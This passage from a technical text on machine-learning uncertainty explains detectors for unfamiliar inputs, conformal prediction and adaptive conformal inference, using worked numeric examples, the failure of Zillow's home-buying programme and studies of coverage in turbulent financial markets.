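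Gohil and colleagues didn't test deep ensembles, so we can't tell from their study how the leading method from 2019 would compare in these systems. The study does show that the usefulness of a warning signal depends heavily on the fallback. Asking for a second drive takes little effort and a designer can wait for a simulation, so a crude signal with many false alarms was still useful. The same signal would be much less useful if each alarm required an expert's time.

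## Detectors that try to flag unfamiliar inputs

The classifiers in the benchmark of corrupted pictures often gave confident answers to inputs that belonged to none of their classes. Developers can try to catch such inputs by training a second model to estimate how probable each input is, and withholding the classifier's answer when that probability is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail badly. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

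The second model here is a *generative model*, which learns the distribution of the pictures themselves, whereas a classifier learns only which label goes with each picture. Glow, the type the researchers studied most closely, reversibly converts a picture into a list of numbers that follow a simple bell curve, so it can compute an exact probability density for any picture. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the density in bits per dimension, a logarithmic scale on which lower values mean higher density. The average was 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.389 for the house numbers. A picture this size has 3,072 numbers, so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per picture, which means the density was typically higher for house numbers by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 3,300.

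Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than new pictures of clothing. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher density than new pictures of house numbers, so the effect occurs in only one direction.

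### Why a high density does not make a picture typical

The most probable outcome can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. It is about 10^70 times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. But nobody would expect to see it, because more than 10^290 sequences contain exactly 600 heads and only one is all heads. Similarly, the probability of landing in a region is roughly the density there multiplied by the region's volume, and in thousands of dimensions the region around the density's peak has almost no volume.

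Suppose a model's density is a bell curve with a variance of 1 in each of 3,072 directions, and that this exactly fits the training pictures. New pictures with the same average but a variance of only 0.8 in each direction lie closer to the peak, so their expected log density is higher than the training pictures' by (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1 per direction, or about 307 in total. The model therefore assigns them a far higher density, even though it would almost never generate a picture so close to the peak.

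Nalisnick and colleagues found that the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but that the variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. In their words, the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs. Their derivation is a rough approximation for a simplified version of Glow, but its predictions held up. Making pictures greyer, which reduces the variance, raised their density. Pictures of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

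A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposed flagging an input when its density is unusually high or low for the training data. This caught the unfamiliar pictures in several of the cases where the simple rule had failed, but it can still miss a new kind of picture whose density happens to be normal.

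A density model also supplies only half of the comparison that detection requires. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

odds = [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)] × prior odds

and the model estimates only the denominator. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example in which a worse model of the familiar data is a better detector. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. It ranks an unfamiliar value as more suspicious than a familiar one in about 86% of random pairs. A model centred absurdly far to the left would treat larger values as more suspicious and get 92% of the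 pairs right.

### Detectors built on a classifier

Most detectors avoid modelling the pictures and reuse a classifier that already exists. The simplest is the *maximum softmax probability*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016:

confidence = max over k of p(class k | x)

The detector flags an input when this falls below a threshold. Li and colleagues describe it as still highly competitive.

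Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, so it discards their overall size. The *energy score*, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps it:

energy = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Class scores of 4, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 87% and an energy of about −4.1. Scores of 14, 12 and 10 give the same confidence but an energy of −14.1. The detector flags inputs with high energy, on the assumption that familiar pictures tend to produce large scores.

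Distance-based detectors look at an earlier stage of the network. Just before the last layer, the network describes each picture with a list of numbers called *features*, written h(x) here. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far these features lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class c:

distance = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ records how much each feature normally varies within a class and how the features vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the class average along the first feature has a squared distance of 25, but an input 5 units away along the second has a squared distance of only 0.25, because variation of that size is normal for the second feature.

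The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Nearest-neighbour* detectors drop this assumption and use the distance to the k-th closest training example, ‖h(x) − h(x_(k))‖, but the system has to store the training features and search them for every new input.

Another approach, *outlier exposure*, changes the training itself. Developers collect example outliers and train the classifier to be maximally unsure about them:

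loss = average of −log p(correct class) on training data + α × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p(class k) on outliers

The number α sets how much the outliers count. With ten classes, the outlier term is 2.3 if the classifier gives each class a probability of 10%, and about 4.2 if it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities on the outliers, in the hope that it will do the same on other unfamiliar inputs.

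### How well detectors do on near and far classes

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random unfamiliar input than to a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds for flagging an input, but a working system must use a single threshold.

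The other measure, FPR95, is the detector's error rate on either familiar or unfamiliar inputs when its threshold is set so that it classifies 95% of the other kind correctly. Some papers set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. Others, including Li and colleagues' paper, set it to let 95% of familiar inputs through and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also get through.

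Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector passes 95% of the familiar ones and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. It catches 40 unfamiliar inputs and raises 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 13 is genuine. The 60% error rate is realistic, since Li and colleagues found an average above 60% for four detectors based on class scores, including softmax and energy, across 14 ImageNet classifiers.

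Results depend heavily on how closely the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, divides its test sets into *near* and *far*. Near sets contain new classes in a similar style, while far sets also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, for example, the near sets include CIFAR-10, and the far sets listed in *GROOD* (2023) are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

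The table gives results from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). The paper's detector uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from the internet, to compare each picture with the names of the familiar classes and with other texts.

| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, objects outside ImageNet's classes (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
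| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Digits are easy to tell from photographs, and a detector that does so without error can still have an error rate of 60% when the unfamiliar inputs are photographs similar to the familiar ones. CLIP also has an advantage in the comparison because its very large training set almost certainly contained digits, textures and most of the "unfamiliar" objects, which are new only in the sense that they are not on the task's list of classes.

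Older detectors can do much worse. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that an ensemble version of the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 66.5% on the far sets for CIFAR-100 and 46.7% on the near sets, where guessing would score 50%.

No detector works best on every kind of unfamiliar input. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) tested detectors on pictures of plankton and found that one called Residual did well on inputs very different from the familiar classes but poorly on similar ones. The energy score and two related methods showed the opposite pattern. Most detectors did better on the similar inputs, so resembling the familiar classes does not always make an input harder to detect.

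### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier can become more confident as inputs get farther from its training data. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. These networks divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use this to prove that confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

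Multiplying any input by a growing number moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rates in that region, the gap between the highest score and the others almost always grows without limit.

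Suppose two classes have scores of 1 and 0 at some point in the final region. Softmax turns these into 73% and 27%. Ten times further out, if we ignore constant terms, the scores are 10 and 0 and the confidence is 99.995%, although the input is no closer to any example of the leading class. Temperature scaling only means that the confidence reaches this level further out. With a temperature of 2, it is 99.3% at the same point and 99.995% at twice the distance. The energy score fails here too, because the energy falls from −1.3 to −10, which makes the input look more familiar.

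The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a picture can move outwards. Hein and colleagues therefore tested whether the problem arises within that limit. They multiplied random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of about 8, and then cut the values back to the permitted range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting pictures. It also averaged 83% confidence on smoothed noise that they had not multiplied, compared with 95% on real test pictures.

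Their repair is a form of outlier exposure that needs no collection of outliers. Half of the pictures in each training batch are noise, which the method first alters slightly to make the classifier as confident as possible. The classifier then learns to give every class the same probability on the altered noise. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on such noise fell from 100% to 11%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the share of house-number pictures accepted, which look nothing like those in CIFAR-10, fell from 78% to 12%. But the share fell only from 72% to 71% for CIFAR-100 pictures, which are similar to those in CIFAR-10 but come from new classes.

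In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) extend the argument to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and to inputs in which only one value becomes extreme, such as a single measurement in a patient's record. They prove that under mild conditions the usual measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the average prediction and the disagreement between networks, settle at fixed values as that measurement grows.

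A fixed value can still be high. An alarm based on disagreement would still go off if the networks settled on different classes, but not if they all settled on the same one. Which happens depends on how the networks extend patterns from the training data, so the result shows that the alarm is unreliable, not that it always fails. The theorem can also fail near boundaries between classes, and the paper's experiments use only a small artificial dataset. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result holds for GELU, a smoother function that many newer networks use in place of ReLU.

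Other repairs change the network or add to it. In a *radial basis function* network, each training example contributes less to the class scores the farther it is from the input. When an input is far from all the examples, the scores approach zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that the class probabilities become nearly equal. They regard extending this result to modern deep networks as an important open problem. Ulmer and Cinà list several attempts, including networks whose features preserve distances between inputs, networks that output a distribution over the class probabilities, and Bayesian treatments of an existing network.

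### When detection is possible in principle

Theorists have asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. The algorithm is given the possible combinations of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, but not which one is real. Detection is *learnable* if, with enough familiar examples, an algorithm has a high probability of getting as close as required to the lowest possible error rate.

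In 2022, Fang and colleagues gave largely negative answers to the question of whether a detector can learn to flag unfamiliar inputs. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), they showed that perfect detection is impossible if the same input can come from both the familiar and the unfamiliar distribution. Even if the two never overlap, no learner with a limited range of possible rules can succeed in every case. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) notes that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice, and gives exact conditions for learnability in certain practical settings.

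The trouble is that any finite sample leaves gaps between the examples. A gap might contain more familiar inputs that the learner hasn't seen yet, or it might contain an unfamiliar class. Without further assumptions, the sample is compatible with both. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this defeats every learner, including one with an unlimited range of rules, and then work out which extra assumptions help:

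| What the learner may assume | Learnable? | Can the learner know in advance how many examples are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are also separated by a known minimum distance | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
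| They do not overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

If unfamiliar inputs are always more than 1 unit from every possible familiar input, the learner can simply accept anything within 1 unit of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as it gets more training examples.

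Distance-based detectors follow similar logic, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that they succeed on benchmarks because the test sets have convenient properties such as this separation. The benchmark results fit that explanation, since digits are far from photographs, while a new class of photographs may not be far from the familiar ones. But the guarantee requires a gap in the space where the detector measures distance, and a network's features may not separate cats from dogs even though they look different.

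### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that this problem is inherent in detectors that rely on a classifier. Distance-based detectors check whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and detectors based on class scores check whether the classifier's choice of label is uncertain. Neither method tests whether the input comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot fix this.

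Researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. It was about 95% accurate on its own three classes, but the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537 for the dogs. The classifier had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely. To estimate the best that any distance-based detector could do, the researchers also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Even with this unfair advantage, and with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier still had more than 5% error on a difficult set of new classes.

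A classifier's uncertainty about the label can be a misleading guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Detectors based on class scores separated these familiar pictures from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. ImageNet classifiers were also as sure about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as they were about familiar pictures.

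Li and colleagues extend the criticism to ensembles and Bayesian methods. They argue that with unlimited training data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer on fixed features became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training data grew. The argument about unlimited data is not fully general, because some weights in a larger model may stay undetermined however much of the same data it is trained on. An example is the weights on the corner pixels, which are always black in the handwritten digit images.

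The most direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train the classifier to put example outliers in it. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble the outliers.

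However, the same experiment shows that detectors can work when developers know what kind of input to expect. Li and colleagues found that restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most relevant features improved its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best features for one kind of unfamiliar picture worsened detection of other kinds, so developers need to know the kind in advance to choose the right features. Sometimes that is realistic. Operators of underwater plankton cameras know that bubbles and drifting particles will appear, and can collect examples. On the road, each unfamiliar input may be different, which is one reason a detector can only be part of a vehicle's safety case.

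### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A model can be right about an unfamiliar input. Suppose a classifier reads 900 scans from a familiar camera with 95% accuracy and 100 scans from a new camera with 90% accuracy. It makes 45 errors on the familiar scans and 10 on the new ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scans would flag all 100 from the new camera. Withholding the classifier's answers on those scans would prevent only 10 of the 55 errors and discard 90 correct answers. If the 100 scans instead showed a disease that the classifier had no label for, every answer on them would be wrong, and the same detector would prevent 100 of 145 errors.

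Flagging is therefore most useful for new classes, where the classifier has no right answer to choose. When only the appearance of the input has changed, it is often better for the classifier to cope with the change. These two aims can conflict. In Li and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%. For this reason, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added a "full-spectrum" test that assesses both abilities together.

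The distinction also weakens part of the criticism of softmax confidence. Flagging a familiar picture with several objects counts as an error in a detection benchmark, but a system that is allowed to abstain can reasonably reject such a picture as ambiguous.

An alarm also gives little indication of what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examined several detectors for CIFAR-10, including Mahalanobis and energy. The detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar picture overlapped heavily. A clinic with such an alarm wouldn't know whether the scan was blurred and should be retaken, or the patient had an unknown disease and should see a specialist.

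## Zillow's home-buying programme and price forecasts in changing markets

A house-price model can fail on houses just like those in its training data, because the price of the same house changes from month to month. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would not flag these houses. Zillow, an American property website, had this problem with Zillow Offers, a programme that bought, renovated and resold homes. In November 2021 the company announced it would close the programme, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

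### How Zillow Offers worked and why it closed

Zillow Offers was an *iBuyer*, or instant buyer, a business that uses an automated valuation model to make homeowners cash offers within hours and earns money from fees and from reselling the homes at a higher price. Zillow therefore had to forecast what each home would sell for three to six months later. According to Zillow Group's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), the plan required results within 2 percentage points of breaking even, but the margin on its homes fell from 5.8% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

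Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. The company as a whole made a net loss of $328 million that quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy, and planned to cut about 25% of its workforce.

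Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reported that Zillow still had 7,000 homes to sell for a total of $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. The write-down per home was roughly 8% of that average price.

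Barton said the pandemic had first frozen the housing market and then caused an unprecedented rise in prices, which the company's simulations had not allowed for. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said that prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast in the first half of 2021, and the company decided to buy homes more quickly. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half, and Zillow had agreed to pay more than the homes would sell for. By Parker's account, the forecasts were wrong, but management's decision to buy faster determined how many homes they were applied to.

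Renovation was another problem. Zillow had already paused its purchases in October, and Blake (2021), in *Zillow to kill its iBuying program*, notes that the company blamed the pause at the time on a lack of operational capacity. Labour and materials were scarce, so repairs were delayed. Such delays also make forecasting harder, because when a home takes longer to resell, its price must be predicted further ahead.

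Zillow's competitor Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter, 79% more than in the previous one, and expected further growth (RISMedia, 2021). The turbulent market therefore did not force every iBuyer to stop, although rising purchases don't prove that Opendoor's prices were right.

The programme may also have failed because of which owners chose to sell to it. Bill Wheaton, a housing economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the radio network NPR that owners know what is wrong with their homes, and that those who choose an iBuyer are the ones whose homes are hard to sell. Economists call this *adverse selection*. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a teaching case for business students by Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022), presents it as one possible reason for the failure.

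The published accounts do not show how much each cause contributed, and nothing in them suggests that better estimates of uncertainty would have saved the programme. Barton said that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. He objected that the business had to become much larger to offer competitive prices, which would put too much of the company's capital at risk.

### How unbiased offers lose money

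Adverse selection can turn forecast errors into losses even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose a home is worth V and the firm offers V + e, where the error e follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The owner knows what the home is worth and accepts only if the offer is higher. The firm then buys only the homes it has overvalued, and the average error in the upper half of a bell curve is

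average overpayment = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

With an error of s = 5%, the firm overpays by 4% on average, or $16,000 on a $400,000 home. With s = 10%, it overpays by 8%, or $32,000. Testing the model on all homes would show no bias, because the undervalued homes would balance the overvalued ones. The firm loses money because the owners of undervalued homes don't sell to it.

The obvious defence is to offer less than the model's estimate. The table applies the same calculation to lower offers.

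| Offers lowered by | s = 5%: owners who accept | s = 5%: average overpayment | s = 10%: owners who accept | s = 10%: average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 4.0% | 50% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 16% | 2.6% | 31% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 2% | 1.9% | 16% | 5.3% |

Lower offers reduce the overpayment but can't remove it if owners care only about price, because those owners refuse any offer below the home's value. To avoid overpaying on average, the firm needs owners who will give up some money for a quick sale. If owners will accept 3.6% less than the home is worth, and the firm lowers its offers by 3.6%, half of them still accept and the average overpayment is 0.8s − 3.6%. The firm then breaks even on the purchase price when s is about 4.5%. With s = 10%, it still overpays by 4.4% on average.

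The formula also assumes that owners know exactly what their homes are worth. If an owner's estimate has an independent error as large as the firm's, the overpayment at s = 5% falls from 4% to about 2.8%. It disappears only if the owner's decision does not depend on the firm's error.

An error in the forecast for the whole market increases the damage. If s is 5% and every offer is also 3% too high, 73% of owners accept and the average overpayment is 5.3%. If every offer is 3% too low, only 27% accept. So a firm whose market forecasts are too high as often as they are too low will buy most of its homes when the forecasts are too high.

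With s = 10%, the simple formula gives a loss that matches Zillow's write-down of about 8% per home, but this match is weak evidence of adverse selection. A market slowdown could have caused the same loss, and the write-down also reflects renovation and selling costs.

### Evidence from firms that buy homes by algorithm

Research on several iBuyers is more consistent with the selection effect than with a firm that always overpays. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for comparable homes in the same area at the same time. The iBuyers' gross return, before costs, was about 5%. Sellers to iBuyers gave up about $9,000 on average to sell immediately.

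The firms also avoided homes their models could not price well. Recorded characteristics, such as size and location, explained more than 80% of the variation in the prices of homes iBuyers traded, but only 68% for other homes. A view or a neglected house next door affects the price but is hard to record. iBuyers bought nothing in the quarter of the market that was hardest to price, and they made their lowest returns on the harder-to-price homes they did buy. Refusing to bid on such homes is a form of abstention, and it suggests the firms had some idea where their models were unreliable.

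Buchak and colleagues then simulated the market to separate the causes. When the simulated iBuyers could judge a home's quality only by features a contract can specify, their market share fell from about 5% to just above 1%. A slow buyer with perfect information had a share close to zero, because owners sell to these firms for speed. Zhang, Lu and Gui describe the same difficulty in *iBuyer vs Agent*. A fast offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so the firm relies on what the seller reports.

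None of this measures the overpayment directly, so it can't confirm the figure of 0.8s. The data cover only 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where two of the researchers work. The study explains why home-buying firms are vulnerable to errors in individual valuations, but it doesn't test how they cope when prices change direction across the whole market.

### Conformal prediction

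A home-buying firm could attach an interval to each price forecast with conformal prediction, the method that Gohil and colleagues added to the processor-allocation system Sinan. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik introduced the idea in 1998. Its guarantee concerns *interval coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. The usual version has four steps:

1. Set aside n past sales that the model did not learn from.
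2. For each one, compute the size of the model's error, |actual price − predicted price|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new home, give the interval from the predicted price − q to the predicted price + q.

With 99 past errors and a target of 90%, the position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is $32,000 and the model values a new home at $400,000, the interval runs from $368,000 to $432,000.

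The guarantee assumes that nothing distinguishes the new sale from the 99 old ones, so its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. The price falls inside the interval when the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. With only eight past errors, the formula requires the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or its errors do not follow a bell curve. A bad model has large past errors and therefore gets wide intervals. But the argument does require *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable. If someone shuffled the 100 sales, nobody could tell which one was new. A rise or fall in the market breaks exchangeability, because the latest sale then differs systematically from the earlier ones.

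Fixed-width intervals are also too narrow for unusual homes and too wide for ordinary ones. A common improvement is to divide each error by the size the model predicted for it, then multiply q by the predicted error size for the new home. The width then varies between homes, but it still doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) points out that standard conformal intervals do not separate noise from ignorance.

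### Coverage for the average home and for the homes a firm buys

The 90% is an average over all homes, and coverage can differ widely between groups. For example, if a fifth of homes are unusual, and the intervals contain the price of 70% of those and 95% of the rest, overall coverage is still 90%.

The homes that matter most to the firm are the ones it buys, and sellers' decisions determine which those are. In the earlier example with s = 5%, a 90% conformal interval extends about 8.2% either side of the estimate. If the firm offers its full estimate and sellers accept only when that is more than the home is worth, the interval still covers 90% of the homes it buys, because the errors are as large as before. But every miss is now a home worth less than the bottom of its interval, so the share of such homes doubles from 5% to 10%.

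Lower offers make the intervals less reliable for the homes the firm buys, although the intervals still contain the value of 90% of the homes it makes an offer on. If the firm offers 5% less than its estimate, it buys only homes that it has overvalued by more than 5%, and the intervals contain the value of about 68% of them. If it offers 10% less, the offer is below the bottom of the interval. An owner who cares only about price will accept it only if the home is worth even less, so the intervals contain the value of none of the homes the firm buys.

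A two-sided interval is poorly suited to a buyer because only overpaying causes a loss. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) notes that the ordinary guarantee applies to both ends together, not to either end alone. A firm can use signed errors to calibrate only the lower end, which fixes that problem but not the one caused by selection.

A 90% guarantee for every kind of home would be better still. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) cites a proof by Barber and colleagues that no method can provide this exactly without assumptions about the data. A method can calibrate a few known groups separately, provided each has enough past cases. For example, the firm could calibrate its intervals using only errors on homes it had bought. These intervals would reflect the effect of selection only until the firm changed its offers, because different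 owners would then accept.

### Reweighting past errors

Several methods try to repair conformal prediction when the new cases differ from the old ones. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that it is enough to reweight the past errors if only the mix of cases has changed. Each past case gets the weight

weight = probability of such a case now / probability of such a case in the past

If old houses made up 10% of past sales and make up 30% of new ones, each error on an old house gets a weight of 3, and each error on another house gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The method then finds the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, with a small correction for the new case.

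Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the ratio must be known or very accurately estimated, and that the relation between a home's features and its price must stay the same. Zillow's situation would have violated the second condition in two ways. When the market slows, the same house sells for a different price than the earlier data imply. When owners decide whether to sell based on defects the firm has not recorded, a purchased home is worth less than another with the same recorded features.

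### Learning from each miss

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed, makes no attempt to model the change. It widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success. The method keeps a working miss rate α_t, which it uses in place of the target α, and updates it after each outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the step size. With a target of α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, so the next interval is slightly wider. A success raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the working rate can settle only if about one interval in ten misses.

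This gives a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the data at all. After T forecasts, the difference between the actual miss rate and α is at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α_1 is the starting value. With the settings above, the limit is 181/T. After 250 forecasts, about one trading year, it is 72 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. It takes about 18,100 daily forecasts, or more than 70 years of trading, to bring the limit down to one percentage point. This is the worst case, and the method usually does much better.

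Larger steps shorten the wait but make the intervals erratic. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row would push the working rate below zero, and the method would then produce an infinitely wide interval. Coverage alone is also an incomplete test, just as calibration is for a forecaster who always states the base rate. A method that gave infinitely wide intervals on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would meet a 90% target while providing no information.

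Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the volatility of share prices, measured by the square of each day's return. They made the forecasts with GARCH, a standard volatility model, which they refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. They compared adaptive intervals with intervals that kept α fixed at 10%, and measured coverage over moving periods of 500 trading days.

The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to the 90% target throughout, within the range expected from chance alone. The fixed method's coverage was sometimes far from this target, for example on shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers looked at 12 shares and chose four to display because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12. The adaptive method's coverage varied much more when they did not measure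 each error relative to the predicted volatility.

Averages over 500 days are a poor guide to a bad week, when an investor may need the interval most. More recent studies have therefore separated calm days from turbulent ones.

### Turbulent days in financial markets

*Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage* (Han and Lin, 2026) applied adaptive conformal inference to the gap between a day's highest and lowest price for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large American companies. The test covered 2012 to 2025. Each interval used the most recent 250 errors, and the target coverage was again 90%.

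Overall coverage was 90.0% for both groups. On the 156 days that followed a reading of 30 or more on the VIX, an index of how much volatility investors expect, coverage was only 75.8% for the funds and 77.6% for the companies. These days made up just 4% of the test, so the low coverage on them hardly affected the average. Without the adaptive updates, coverage on the same days was even lower, at 69.9% and 72.7%.

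One reason is that calm periods can last longer than the record. After 250 calm days, the method has discarded every error from the last turbulent period, so it has only errors from calm days to use when the next one starts. Han and Lin tried keeping some of the older errors and using them when the VIX returned to a similar level. The table gives the results for the turbulent days, with widths in approximate percentage points.

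| Errors used for the interval | Funds: interval coverage | Funds: width | Companies: interval coverage | Companies: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent 250 | 75.8% | 2.6 | 77.6% | 3.7 |
| Same storage limit, with some errors kept from similar periods | 84.8% | 3.5 | 86.2% | 4.7 |
| Recent errors plus all older ones from similar periods | 90.1% | 4.2 | 90.9% | 5.7 |

Keeping old errors chosen without regard to volatility helped much less, as did keeping only the oldest errors. Errors from earlier turbulent periods helped most in the first five days after turbulence returned, then less as the ordinary record filled with new turbulent-period errors. The evidence comes from only 13 turbulent episodes, and the funds and companies went through the same ones, so they are not independent tests. The remedy also depends on the new crisis resembling an old one.

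Schmitt studied *value at risk*, a daily limit that an investor's losses should exceed only rarely, in this case on 1% of days. The study compared methods on the American stock market from 2018 to 2024 and looked separately at the 20% of days with the highest recent volatility. When the underlying forecast adapted slowly because it used the last 500 days of returns, losses exceeded the limit on 2.3% of these volatile days with adaptive conformal inference and on 0.9% with Schmitt's own method.

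That method weights past errors by how recent they are and by how closely the market at the time resembled today's:

weight = exp(−λ × age) × exp(−distance² / 2h²)

The distance is based on recent volatility and the size of recent price movements. λ and h determine how quickly the weight falls with age and distance. The limit can rise as soon as volatility does, whereas adaptive conformal inference raises it only after losses exceed it. The extra safety required a higher limit, on average 5.2% of the portfolio's value instead of 4.6%, and a bank may have to hold more capital against a higher limit.

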